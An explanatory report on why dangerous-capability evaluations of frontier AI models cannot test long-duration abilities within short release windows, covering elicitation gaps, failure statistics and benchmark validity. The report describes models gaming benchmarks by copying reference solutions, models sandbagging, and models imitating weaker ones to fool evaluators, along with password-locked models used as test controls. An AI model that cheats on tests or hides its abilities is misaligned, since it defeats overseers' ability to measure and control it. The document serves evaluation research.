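# Limits of benchmarks and evaluations for dangerous AI capabilities that cannot be tested in weeks

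## What are dangerous-capability evaluations, and which abilities can they not test in weeks?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests themselves and also give government institutes and a few independent groups early access for testing. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues made an early proposal for such evaluations in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They wanted the results to inform whether a company trains a model, lets its own staff use it or releases it.

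Those decisions follow a commercial schedule. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected published figures on how long outside testers had before a release, mostly from system cards, the safety reports that companies issue with a new model. An AI model gathered the figures and miclchen spot-checked them, so individual entries may be wrong. For many models, the developers disclosed no figure. The testers below are METR, a nonprofit that studies what models can do with little human direction, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

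| Model | Outside tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days, or about a month, as appropriate for most evaluation methods. Some testers have had too little time to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research, an independent group, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. It had received the first of two pre-release versions 12 days before the launch. More time might have allowed Apollo to make an assessment, but some abilities, such as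 keeping a weapons project going for most of a year or speeding up research across a whole company, would take months to observe under any testing arrangement.

### The basic terms

Most testing of AI models relies on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. A dangerous-capability evaluation may include a benchmark, but it is meant to determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. One example from Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, is the ability to support the production of a biological weapon from start to finish.

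A score describes a model in a particular set-up. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the model's exact version, prompts, tools and computing budget among the conditions of a test. For longer tasks, testers add a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance from a model by improving its set-up or training it further. A test result usually gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because a better set-up might always have produced a better result.

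Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Carro and colleagues class uplift studies as impact evaluation rather than capability evaluation, because these studies treat the model's help as an intervention and measure its effect on human subjects. That distinction is sensible for a taxonomy, but a company deciding on a release needs both kinds of evidence, and for weapons the evidence on uplift matters more.

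Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has the chance. If a model refuses every request for help with a weapon, testers learn something about its propensity but very little about its capability, since a user may find a wording that gets past the refusals. Testers therefore like to have a version that does not refuse. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. Under that rule, before releasing a capable model, the developer has to show separately, and to a very high standard, that it behaves well.

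### The kinds of test and how long they take

Question sets are the quickest evaluations to run. Testers give the model written questions, for instance about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and mark the answers against a key. Even with setup and analysis, this fits into a release schedule. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, spent eight days in April 2026 on its biology evaluations of two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. But Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It does not think these results make a strong case that the risk is high, either.

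In an automated agent task, a model works toward a goal in a computer environment over many steps, and a program checks the outcome. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one suite of such tasks, covering software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The longer ones resemble debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes another fault. METR first tries the model on a small development set to choose a scaffold and remove spurious failures. It then launches six independent runs of each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. These take a day in theory, but the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people have to review runs that look like reward hacks, in which a model gets the score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

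In expert red-teaming, people attack or probe the model in whatever way they think will expose a problem. Shevlane and colleagues report, for example, that GPT-4's red-teamers checked whether the model could purchase certain chemical compounds. The method has no fixed end point, so the time it takes varies widely. According to system cards quoted by miclchen, the US government's testing centre had a week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two to three days of red-teaming, while outside red-teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before its launch.

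Researchers measure uplift in trials that give some participants access to a model and compare their results with those of participants without it. Where the work is physical, participants need a laboratory and time for failed attempts. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind and called the results ambiguous, in part because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. It did not say how many weeks such studies take, but it released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5.

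### Three abilities that exceed the window

The first example is a group that wants to build a weapon over many months with a model's help. Most of that time goes to physical work, as people obtain materials, try something, wait, and revise the plan when it fails. The model would help throughout those rounds, and its advice after the sixth failure may well be more useful than the plan it wrote on the first day. Running more copies of the model doesn't shorten the waiting. Testers can't run the real project, so they use harmless stand-ins for parts of it and then have to judge whether competence at the parts adds up to competence at the whole. The definition of this capability in Shevlane and colleagues' list covers a model that could assemble a biological weapon "with human assistance", so the test also has to vary the human helper's skill.

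A sustained cyber campaign is slow to test because it involves human defenders. A short test can measure whether a model finds one flaw in one program, but Shevlane and colleagues' description of offensive cyber ability also includes making effective decisions once inside a network, and evading both software and human defenders while keeping to an objective. The model's own work could go quickly, since METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks in its suite that they complete. But defenders investigate, change passwords and close holes on their own schedule, over days or weeks, and the attacker's skill lies partly in coping with those responses. A simulated network with scripted defenders saves time, but it removes the live opposition that makes the task hard. A realistic trial would need the target organisation's consent, because without it the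 trial would be an attack.

The acceleration of AI research differs from other dangerous capabilities because it is an effect on a whole organisation, which no single task can capture. Developers watch for it because it might make AI progress much faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress, at the current rate, into months. If agents write a laboratory's code five times as fast, the laboratory as a whole may speed up by much less, because researchers may spend their days waiting for computing time or for someone to decide which experiment to run. It could also speed up by more, if staff begin to attempt projects they would never have started otherwise. The overall effect is hard to measure because there is no identical company without the model to compare against.

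The attempts so far support this. Anthropic relied in part on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR (2026), reviewing that case in May, thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings even for those who saw it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress.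 The word "possible" is an important qualification, and outsiders cannot check the number.

### Where the time goes

Some tests are slow because the task itself is long, as with the weapons project or a campaign against live defenders. Work that takes a programmer a month might take an agent a few days, so a purely digital task may still fit into the weeks available. Work that depends on physical processes or on other people's reactions will not speed up in the same way.

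In other cases, the measurement takes a long time even though the model finishes quickly. METR's thousand runs should take a day, but getting the result takes a week or two. More staff and better automation would help with that delay, but much less with a trial involving people, which needs recruitment, a comparison group and enough participants to tell a real effect from chance.

The remaining source of delay is that some effects appear only after deployment, when many people use a model with tools and in settings that the testers did not have. An extra month of testing before release cannot reveal these effects. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance. They recommend gradual release and continued evaluation for this reason. The problem is worse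 for research acceleration, because the company must use the model internally to learn how it affects the pace of research, and internal use was one of the decisions that the evaluation should have informed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore calls for periodic outside assessment of how developers use AI internally, without waiting for a release.

### From the first proposals to near-saturated suites

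Dangerous-capability evaluation is less than four years old. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's evaluations back to March 2023. METR was then a team at the Alignment Research Center, and it tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread and sustain themselves. Shevlane and colleagues published their proposal that May. Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy on capability thresholds in September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models in five areas. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, lists these as persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

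Since then, models have increasingly become too capable for the tests to measure. The tasks behind METR's original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take eight hours or longer, up from 14. A month later METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that scores were becoming too high to distinguish models or rule out capabilities. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, Newsroom America reports. In one of them, models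 had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful.

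## What does a passed or failed test prove?

When a model breaks into a test server, testers learn that it can break into that server with the tools they gave it. A failed attempt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with a different prompt, more computing power or another try. The record of a failed run often looks much the same in either case.

Successes should therefore shift people's beliefs much more than failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for the question of whether a model can produce some harmful output under any elicitation. If a test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a success that testers can reproduce multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by a hundred. A failure barely changes the odds, however many prompts the testers used, because a model that produces the harmful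 output very rarely would probably not have produced it during the test either.

### The lower bound, written out

Take one model and one task. Let E be the set of all feasible elicitation methods, meaning every combination of prompt, scaffold, tools, computing budget and further training that somebody could actually apply. Let s(e) be the model's success rate with method e. Its true ability at the task is its best rate over the whole set:

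C = max s(e), over all e in E

Testers have time for only some of these methods. Call the ones they try T. The best result they can observe is

O = max s(e), over all e in T

Every method in T is also in E, so O ≤ C. The elicitation gap is C − O, and testers cannot calculate it because C depends on methods they have not tried. More effort can raise O, but the results do not show when O has reached C. If ten further prompts fail to raise O, that is some reason to think more prompting will not raise it either, but it is little evidence about what a new scaffold or fine-tuning would do.

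What a test proves depends heavily on which methods count as "feasible". A hobbyist with a chat window has far fewer methods than a government with a copy of the model, and everyone gains methods as people publish new techniques.

The inequality holds for true success rates, but testers can only estimate these from samples. If they try forty prompts five times each and report the best score, that score partly reflects luck and can exceed C. Testers can correct for this by running the best prompt again on fresh attempts and reporting that result.

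### The arithmetic of failure

Suppose a model fails all n independent runs of a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the seminal warning that a trial without adverse events does not show a treatment to be free of risk.

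If a model fails all 50 independent runs of a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 5.8%. At that rate, someone with 100 tries has a 99.75% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.05²).

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 44% |
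| 2,100 | 0.14% | 13% |

METR runs each task in its main suite six times, although its overall estimates draw on many tasks together. The two largest figures are the sizes of public safety benchmarks that Kaur examines. Lowering the limit to one success per million tries would take about three million failed runs.

Even this limit is sometimes wrong. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) includes a case where the exact success rate could be calculated: 1 in 70, or 1.43%. None of 256 independent runs succeeded, which happens by chance about 2.5% of the time at that rate. The formula gives an upper limit of 1.16% for 256 runs without a success, which is below the true rate. A 95% limit can be too low in this way up to one time in twenty.

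More seriously, the limit applies to only one task in one set-up. If a bug in the scaffold cuts off the model's output halfway, ten thousand failures show only that the model rarely succeeds with that broken scaffold. In the notation above, repeating the same test measures s(e) for only one e in E. A tester who can do 1,000 runs will often learn more by trying 50 different methods 20 times each, even though the statistical limit for each method is then much looser.

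The calculation also assumes independent runs. Test questions often come in families written from one template, and a model that fails one question in a family will tend to fail the others. Kaur estimates that questions in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1, carry only about 29% of the information their number suggests. By this reasoning, an expert who sends a hundred probes and adapts each to the last reply has run one trial. A second trial would have to start from the beginning, with a different operator or at least no memory of the first campaign.

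A test that finds no harmful output is still good evidence about harms that would happen often. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The same result raises the odds of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that public benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

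Testers can also find out how much evidence a failure to elicit an ability provides by running their procedure on a positive control, a reference model that they know has the ability. If a red-teaming campaign draws out the harmful behaviour 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one, one failed campaign divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. If the figures are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns reduce the odds by less than that, because the procedure succeeds against almost any model and its failures are mostly luck. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether the procedure would have detected the ability.

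### Failed steps and long campaigns

Long projects add a difficulty because testers usually run them in pieces. In their 2024 tests of Gemini models, Phuong and colleagues split a task into ordered milestones and ran the model ten times from a prepared state at each one. On "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, two of the models each failed all forty of their unguided runs.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts an agent can make in real use while a record of forty failures still gives 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the number is 169, or 185 by a more exact computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the number is 10.

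Repeated attempts raise the risk faster when an agent keeps its progress after a failure. If the agent has a small chance p of passing each of k milestones and makes B attempts, its chance of finishing is roughly B × p^k when a failure wipes out all progress, because it needs k successes in a row. When it keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (B × p)^k / k!. On a four-step task, doubling the number of attempts therefore multiplies the risk by sixteen if progress is kept and by two if it is lost.

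People who work on a weapon for months mostly keep what they have achieved, because working equipment usually keeps working and people retain the steps they have learned. The smaller of the two figures is therefore the better guide to the projects that testers most want to rule out, but it may still be too generous. The calculation assumes that no route bypasses the milestones, and that an attempt in real use is no likelier to succeed than one from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. An agent or a team that improves with practice breaks the second assumption, which the forty runs do not test.

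### When a pass shows less than it seems

A passed test proves ability only if the model did the task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that looks for ways to score on a benchmark without doing the work. It got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten popular AI agent benchmarks they tested, without solving a single task. Some benchmarks gave the agent access to the reference answers, and others based scores on output that the agent could alter.

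That result shows what the benchmarks permit, but not how often models take advantage of it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 3,810 passing runs by language-model judges, which treated a pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it. On 49 software-engineering tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that several Claude models had all passed, Claude Opus 4.7 had confirmed violations on 24% and Claude Fable 5 on 73%. A common method was to look up the reference solution in the project's stored version history. The newer Fable 5.1 had violations on 11% of the 36 tasks in its comparison, and GPT-6 Astra had none on 96 tasks.

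Comparisons between the models are rough because their set-ups differed. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. Someone looking only at the scores would have thought the newer model was worse.

Other benchmarks have the same problem as SWE-Bench Pro. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the models' developer found some degree of cheating possible on all four agent benchmarks it used, through leaked version history or web searches for the solution. The developer removed the leaked history before producing its scores. A pass obtained by cheating isn't evidence that a model can repair software, but it is evidence of other abilities. Finding a hidden answer takes skill, and in a security evaluation, a model that breaks into the scorer has shown an ability that testers would want to know about.

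A model can also fairly pass a test whose task has little to do with the danger. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people use it to make claims about. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, about half offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In one of the paper's examples, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses convenient numbers, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle large ones.

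Researchers can partly check validity from the scores alone. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on two tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). This check has limited use for weapons, because scores on two biology quizzes can agree perfectly when both measure textbook knowledge, and nobody has a record of real projects to compare them with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive and legally constrained. Most evaluations also test one tool at a time, though a real project might combine several. The report concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

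To argue that a model is dangerous, testers need a stand-in task so hard that any model that succeeds at it could also do the real thing. To argue that a model is safe, they need a task that any successful attacker would have to master. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, emphasise this second requirement, because failing the stand-in shows little about the danger if there is an unforeseen way around it. Easy tasks are therefore better for arguing safety and hard ones for arguing danger, and few tasks serve both purposes. Anthropic's quick biology tests, which its models now mostly pass, are easy, so failing them was evidence of safety, but passing them is only weak evidence of danger.

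A passed test sets a lower bound on the model's capability at the task it performed. Real-world harm also depends on whether someone wants to cause it, has the materials, and overcomes any obstacles.

### Can a test ever give an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities as long as testers infer ability from behaviour. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the model's best performance, and better scaffolds have turned failures into successes before. They add that a model can learn from what it reads during a task. A model with most of the skills needed for a dangerous project may pick up the missing one along the way, and testing each skill separately would not reveal this. A project that lasts months gives the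 model more chances to learn than a test of a few hours.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what the evaluator can perceive. Some models may be able to tell apart everything their evaluator can, and more. Such a model, if it knows how the evaluator sees things, can ignore its finer distinctions and answer exactly as a weaker model would. A weaker model cannot imitate a stronger one this way, because it must give the same answer to inputs it cannot tell apart, and an evaluator who sees the difference will notice. Passing a test therefore shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but cannot show that it has no more. Harder questioning does not help against perfect imitation, so a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating.

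Mahran's theorem is narrower than that conclusion may suggest. It concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for doing a task but far from sufficient. For example, a program that can only copy its input passes Mahran's test. The theorem also shows that a suitable disguise exists, but not that any particular model could find it and keep it up. It rules out a proof of inability, but evidence that a given model is not hiding anything is still possible.

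The reply to both arguments is that a release decision requires a bound only on what will happen in a particular deployment, not on C. Let A be the set of elicitation methods available to the people who might misuse the model there. If, for every method in A, the testers have tried one that works at least as well, then O is both a lower bound on the model's true ability and an upper bound on what those attackers can get out of it, apart from sampling error.

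Barnett and Thiergart accept this for misuse. They say the bar is clear, since evaluators must be better than potential attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think meeting it might be feasible in principle, but consider it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone has met the conditions.

Testers must be at least as capable as the attackers. They can have advantages, such as versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune, while the public gets only monitored access. They lose those advantages if someone steals the model, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart judged that company security was far from robust against determined governments. A skilled team that fails fifty times also has not matched a thousand less skilled users who each try a hundred times, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Developers do not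 always make the comparison with attackers explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework half marks on this point because the framework lists elicitation methods but does not link them to the effort that real attackers might make.

The deployment also has to stay fixed. If users gain new tools or someone publishes a better scaffold, A grows and the old result no longer covers it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can approximate a fixed deployment by repeating the tests at intervals, and can restrict access if the results get worse.

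Finally, the developer needs a safety margin so that it acts well before the measured result reaches the dangerous level. The margin has to cover sampling error, which can be estimated statistically, as well as any capability the testers failed to elicit. Statistical methods can't estimate how much capability was missed, and although past elicitation gaps offer some guidance, the next gap could be larger.

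### People who extract an ability, and models that reveal one

A model could do better after release than in the test for two reasons, which call for different kinds of evidence. Somebody may work on it harder or more cleverly than the testers did. Or the model may meet situations that bring out behaviour it never showed under test, without anyone trying to extract it.

For the human part, the testers stand in for the attackers, so the argument depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. A hundred full-time specialists probably have more of both than any lone attacker, but they may well not have more than a government programme.

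Testers need a stand-in for the model at its most dangerous, such as a copy trained specifically on the dangerous task. This training should remove any underperformance, because a model that underperforms in the test will also underperform on similar training examples and be penalised for it. Each step of this reasoning can fail. A model might hold back only on a few tasks that the training set lacks. Training can penalise underperformance only if people can recognise or demonstrate better performance than the model has shown. Some abilities may also not come from direct training. For example, a model might become able to learn on the job over a month by generalising from training on much shorter periods. Developers who cannot train on month-long tasks would then have no direct way to bring out that ability.

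### Open weights and abilities beyond human level

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run, modify and retrain the model. Most of the conditions for an upper bound then fail. As Barnett and Thiergart observe, attackers are in essentially the same position as the testers, because both can fine-tune the model. Nobody monitors what people do with their own copies. The deployment isn't fixed either, because the developer cannot recall those copies, and any technique invented later will work on them. Over time A expands toward E, and the test result is again only a lower bound.

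Testers with the latest published methods can reasonably make a weaker claim, that they have outdone a lone amateur as of the release date. Even that claim needs a wide margin, because each new technique makes it less reliable. Governments are harder to match, but Barnett and Thiergart suggest that this may matter less while a model does not significantly exceed human ability, since a well-resourced state might find it easier to use its own experts. The exception is a model that allows automation on a scale the state could not otherwise afford.

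Abilities beyond human level cause a different problem, which affects closed models too. Fine-tuning on demonstrations needs examples of the skill, and nobody can write examples of an attack that no human has thought of. If the concern is that the model might act on its own, it isn't enough for testers to elicit as much as human attackers could, because the model may be better at using its abilities than any tester is at eliciting them. Mahran points out that several evaluators together can notice differences that each would miss alone. This lets testers establish a higher minimum for the model's ability, but still not a maximum.

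Testers can draw out more of a model's ability when a program can check the outcome. A software exploit either works or it doesn't, so testers can score it without understanding how the model found it, and can train the model to improve without human examples. They can therefore elicit better-than-human performance on digital tasks that have a quick, reliable score. A weapons project that takes months gives no such score during a test that lasts weeks. Testers can use harmless stand-ins for parts of the project, but these may not measure the right thing.

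## Why do models show less in tests than they can do?

The elicitation gap has several causes, from a badly worded prompt to a model that deliberately holds back. Nobody can measure the whole gap, but researchers have measured parts of it by retesting models under better conditions and by hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it.

### Prompts, scaffolds and tools

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. Models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the poor results were largely due to the test's set-up. The benchmark gave the model a whole source file and required a single string that would break the program, with no reasoning allowed. A human researcher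 would guess, run the program, see what happened and try again.

Their system, Project Naptime, let models work in that way by giving them a code browser, a debugger, a Python interpreter and an automatic check on whether the attack had worked. Models could take up to 16 steps per attempt. The table shows average scores on the buffer overflow tasks, in which the model has to make a program write past the end of a block of memory. A score of 1 means the model fully solved every task.

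| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Meta gave GPT-4 Turbo a score of 0.05 for a single attempt. The often-repeated "20-fold" improvement compares that score with the perfect score that Naptime reached in ten attempts. With one attempt each, the improvement is about 14-fold. Barnett and Thiergart describe the 0.05 as 5% of vulnerabilities exploited, but the scores include partial credit. Glazunov and Brand recorded only partial successes with the original prompt, so GPT-4 Turbo went from solving nothing completely to solving everything.

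The headline rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on the benchmark's other memory tasks makes the results look more impressive than they are. GPT-4 Turbo's published score was 0.16, and it needed twenty attempts to reach 0.76. In one attempt it scored 0.36, and most of that gain came from a more reliable crash detector, which raised the original prompt's score to 0.32 without the scaffold. Glazunov and Brand also found an unintended shortcut in some tasks, and the score for twenty attempts fell to 0.55 after they removed it.

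They also measured the effect of adding one sentence to the prompt. At first, like Meta, they did not tell the model that the buffer overflow tasks required exploiting a vulnerability. When they added this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

It is harder to tell how much the tools contributed, because Glazunov and Brand did not remove them one at a time. The tasks involve converting integers to 32-bit binary, which an interpreter does exactly and a language model may get wrong. Tools also help only a model that can use them. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime, so a tester who had tried the scaffold only on that model might have concluded that scaffolds hardly matter.

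Naptime is one benchmark, but METR found something similar in 2024 on a set of agent tasks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that changes in elicitation made a much larger difference on those tasks than changes in model version.

Some improvements come only after a model's release. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.01 on the buffer overflow tasks with the original prompt. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how Naptime's successor, built around the same model, found a previously unreported flaw in the widely used database SQLite. A release test with the original prompt would not have revealed this ability. But the system was looking for variants of flaws that people had already reported, which is easier than searching from nothing, and Glazunov and Brand had warned that solving isolated challenges is far from doing security research unaided.

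### Computing time per attempt

Most tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments in which it reads and writes. A run that hits the limit counts as a failure even if the model was about to succeed. The limit mattered less when models lost track of long tasks and stopped making progress early. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found in March 2026 that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget on cyber tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

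Those runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. An attacker could easily afford that, and so could a tester with a few dozen tasks. Costs rise when testers need many tasks, several repeats and a range of budgets.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison beyond cyber tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, gave them budgets well above published norms, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

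| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
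| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Testers already use large budgets on the software benchmarks, so the small gains there don't show that budget is unimportant. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench, by contrast, gained almost nothing even though it started from a tiny budget.

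More computing time seems to help most when a model can check its own work. A model can run an exploit to see whether it works, but it has no such test for medical advice. When McFadyen and colleagues let a model resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam, its score rose 25 points if they told it whether each answer was right and 9 points if they did not. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found the same contrast within security work. Extra spending raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve them on a benchmark in which models investigate attacks as defenders.

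A larger token budget may reveal little about a model's ability to help with a weapons project, because the model can't find out whether its advice on a physical procedure was right by thinking for longer. In a real project, people in the laboratory would provide that feedback over months, but a test on paper leaves it out.

The token budget also changes estimates of how fast models are improving. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it is predicted to complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. AISI uses 80% for its cyber tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours, and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

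Testers can learn about a model's limits by plotting success against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score understates what the model can do. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in tests of seven models on two simulated networks. McFadyen and colleagues later saw two of five models level off on a 32-step attack. One was the oldest, which had apparently reached the limit of its ability, and the other was the newest, which by then was completing most of the steps. A flat curve at a low score is better evidence of inability than one failure at a fixed budget, although a different scaffold could still raise the score.

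### Refusals

A model may also score badly on a weapons test because it refuses to answer, so developers test a second, "helpful-only" version that they have not trained to refuse. The finished version of Claude Opus 5 refused a test of running a harmful influence campaign, so Anthropic could judge the model's ability only from the helpful-only version. That version was well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself.

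OpenAI also adjusts scores by counting refusals as successes, which it says gives a conservative upper bound on performance, according to a passage from the GPT-6 Astra system card quoted in the commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30. Its raw score is 50%, and its adjusted score is 80%. The adjustment covers the worst case for refusals, but not for weak prompts or small budgets, so the model could still score above 80% with better elicitation. The adjustment can also make a model look more capable than it is. The commentary suggests that the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores probably came mostly from this way of counting.

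### Testing elicitation on models with a known hidden ability

To test elicitation methods, researchers build positive controls, which are models that have a known ability but normally don't show it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Because they knew how well the models did with the password, they could measure how much of that performance each method recovered.

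On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, further training on a single correct example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, including some locked behind a different password.

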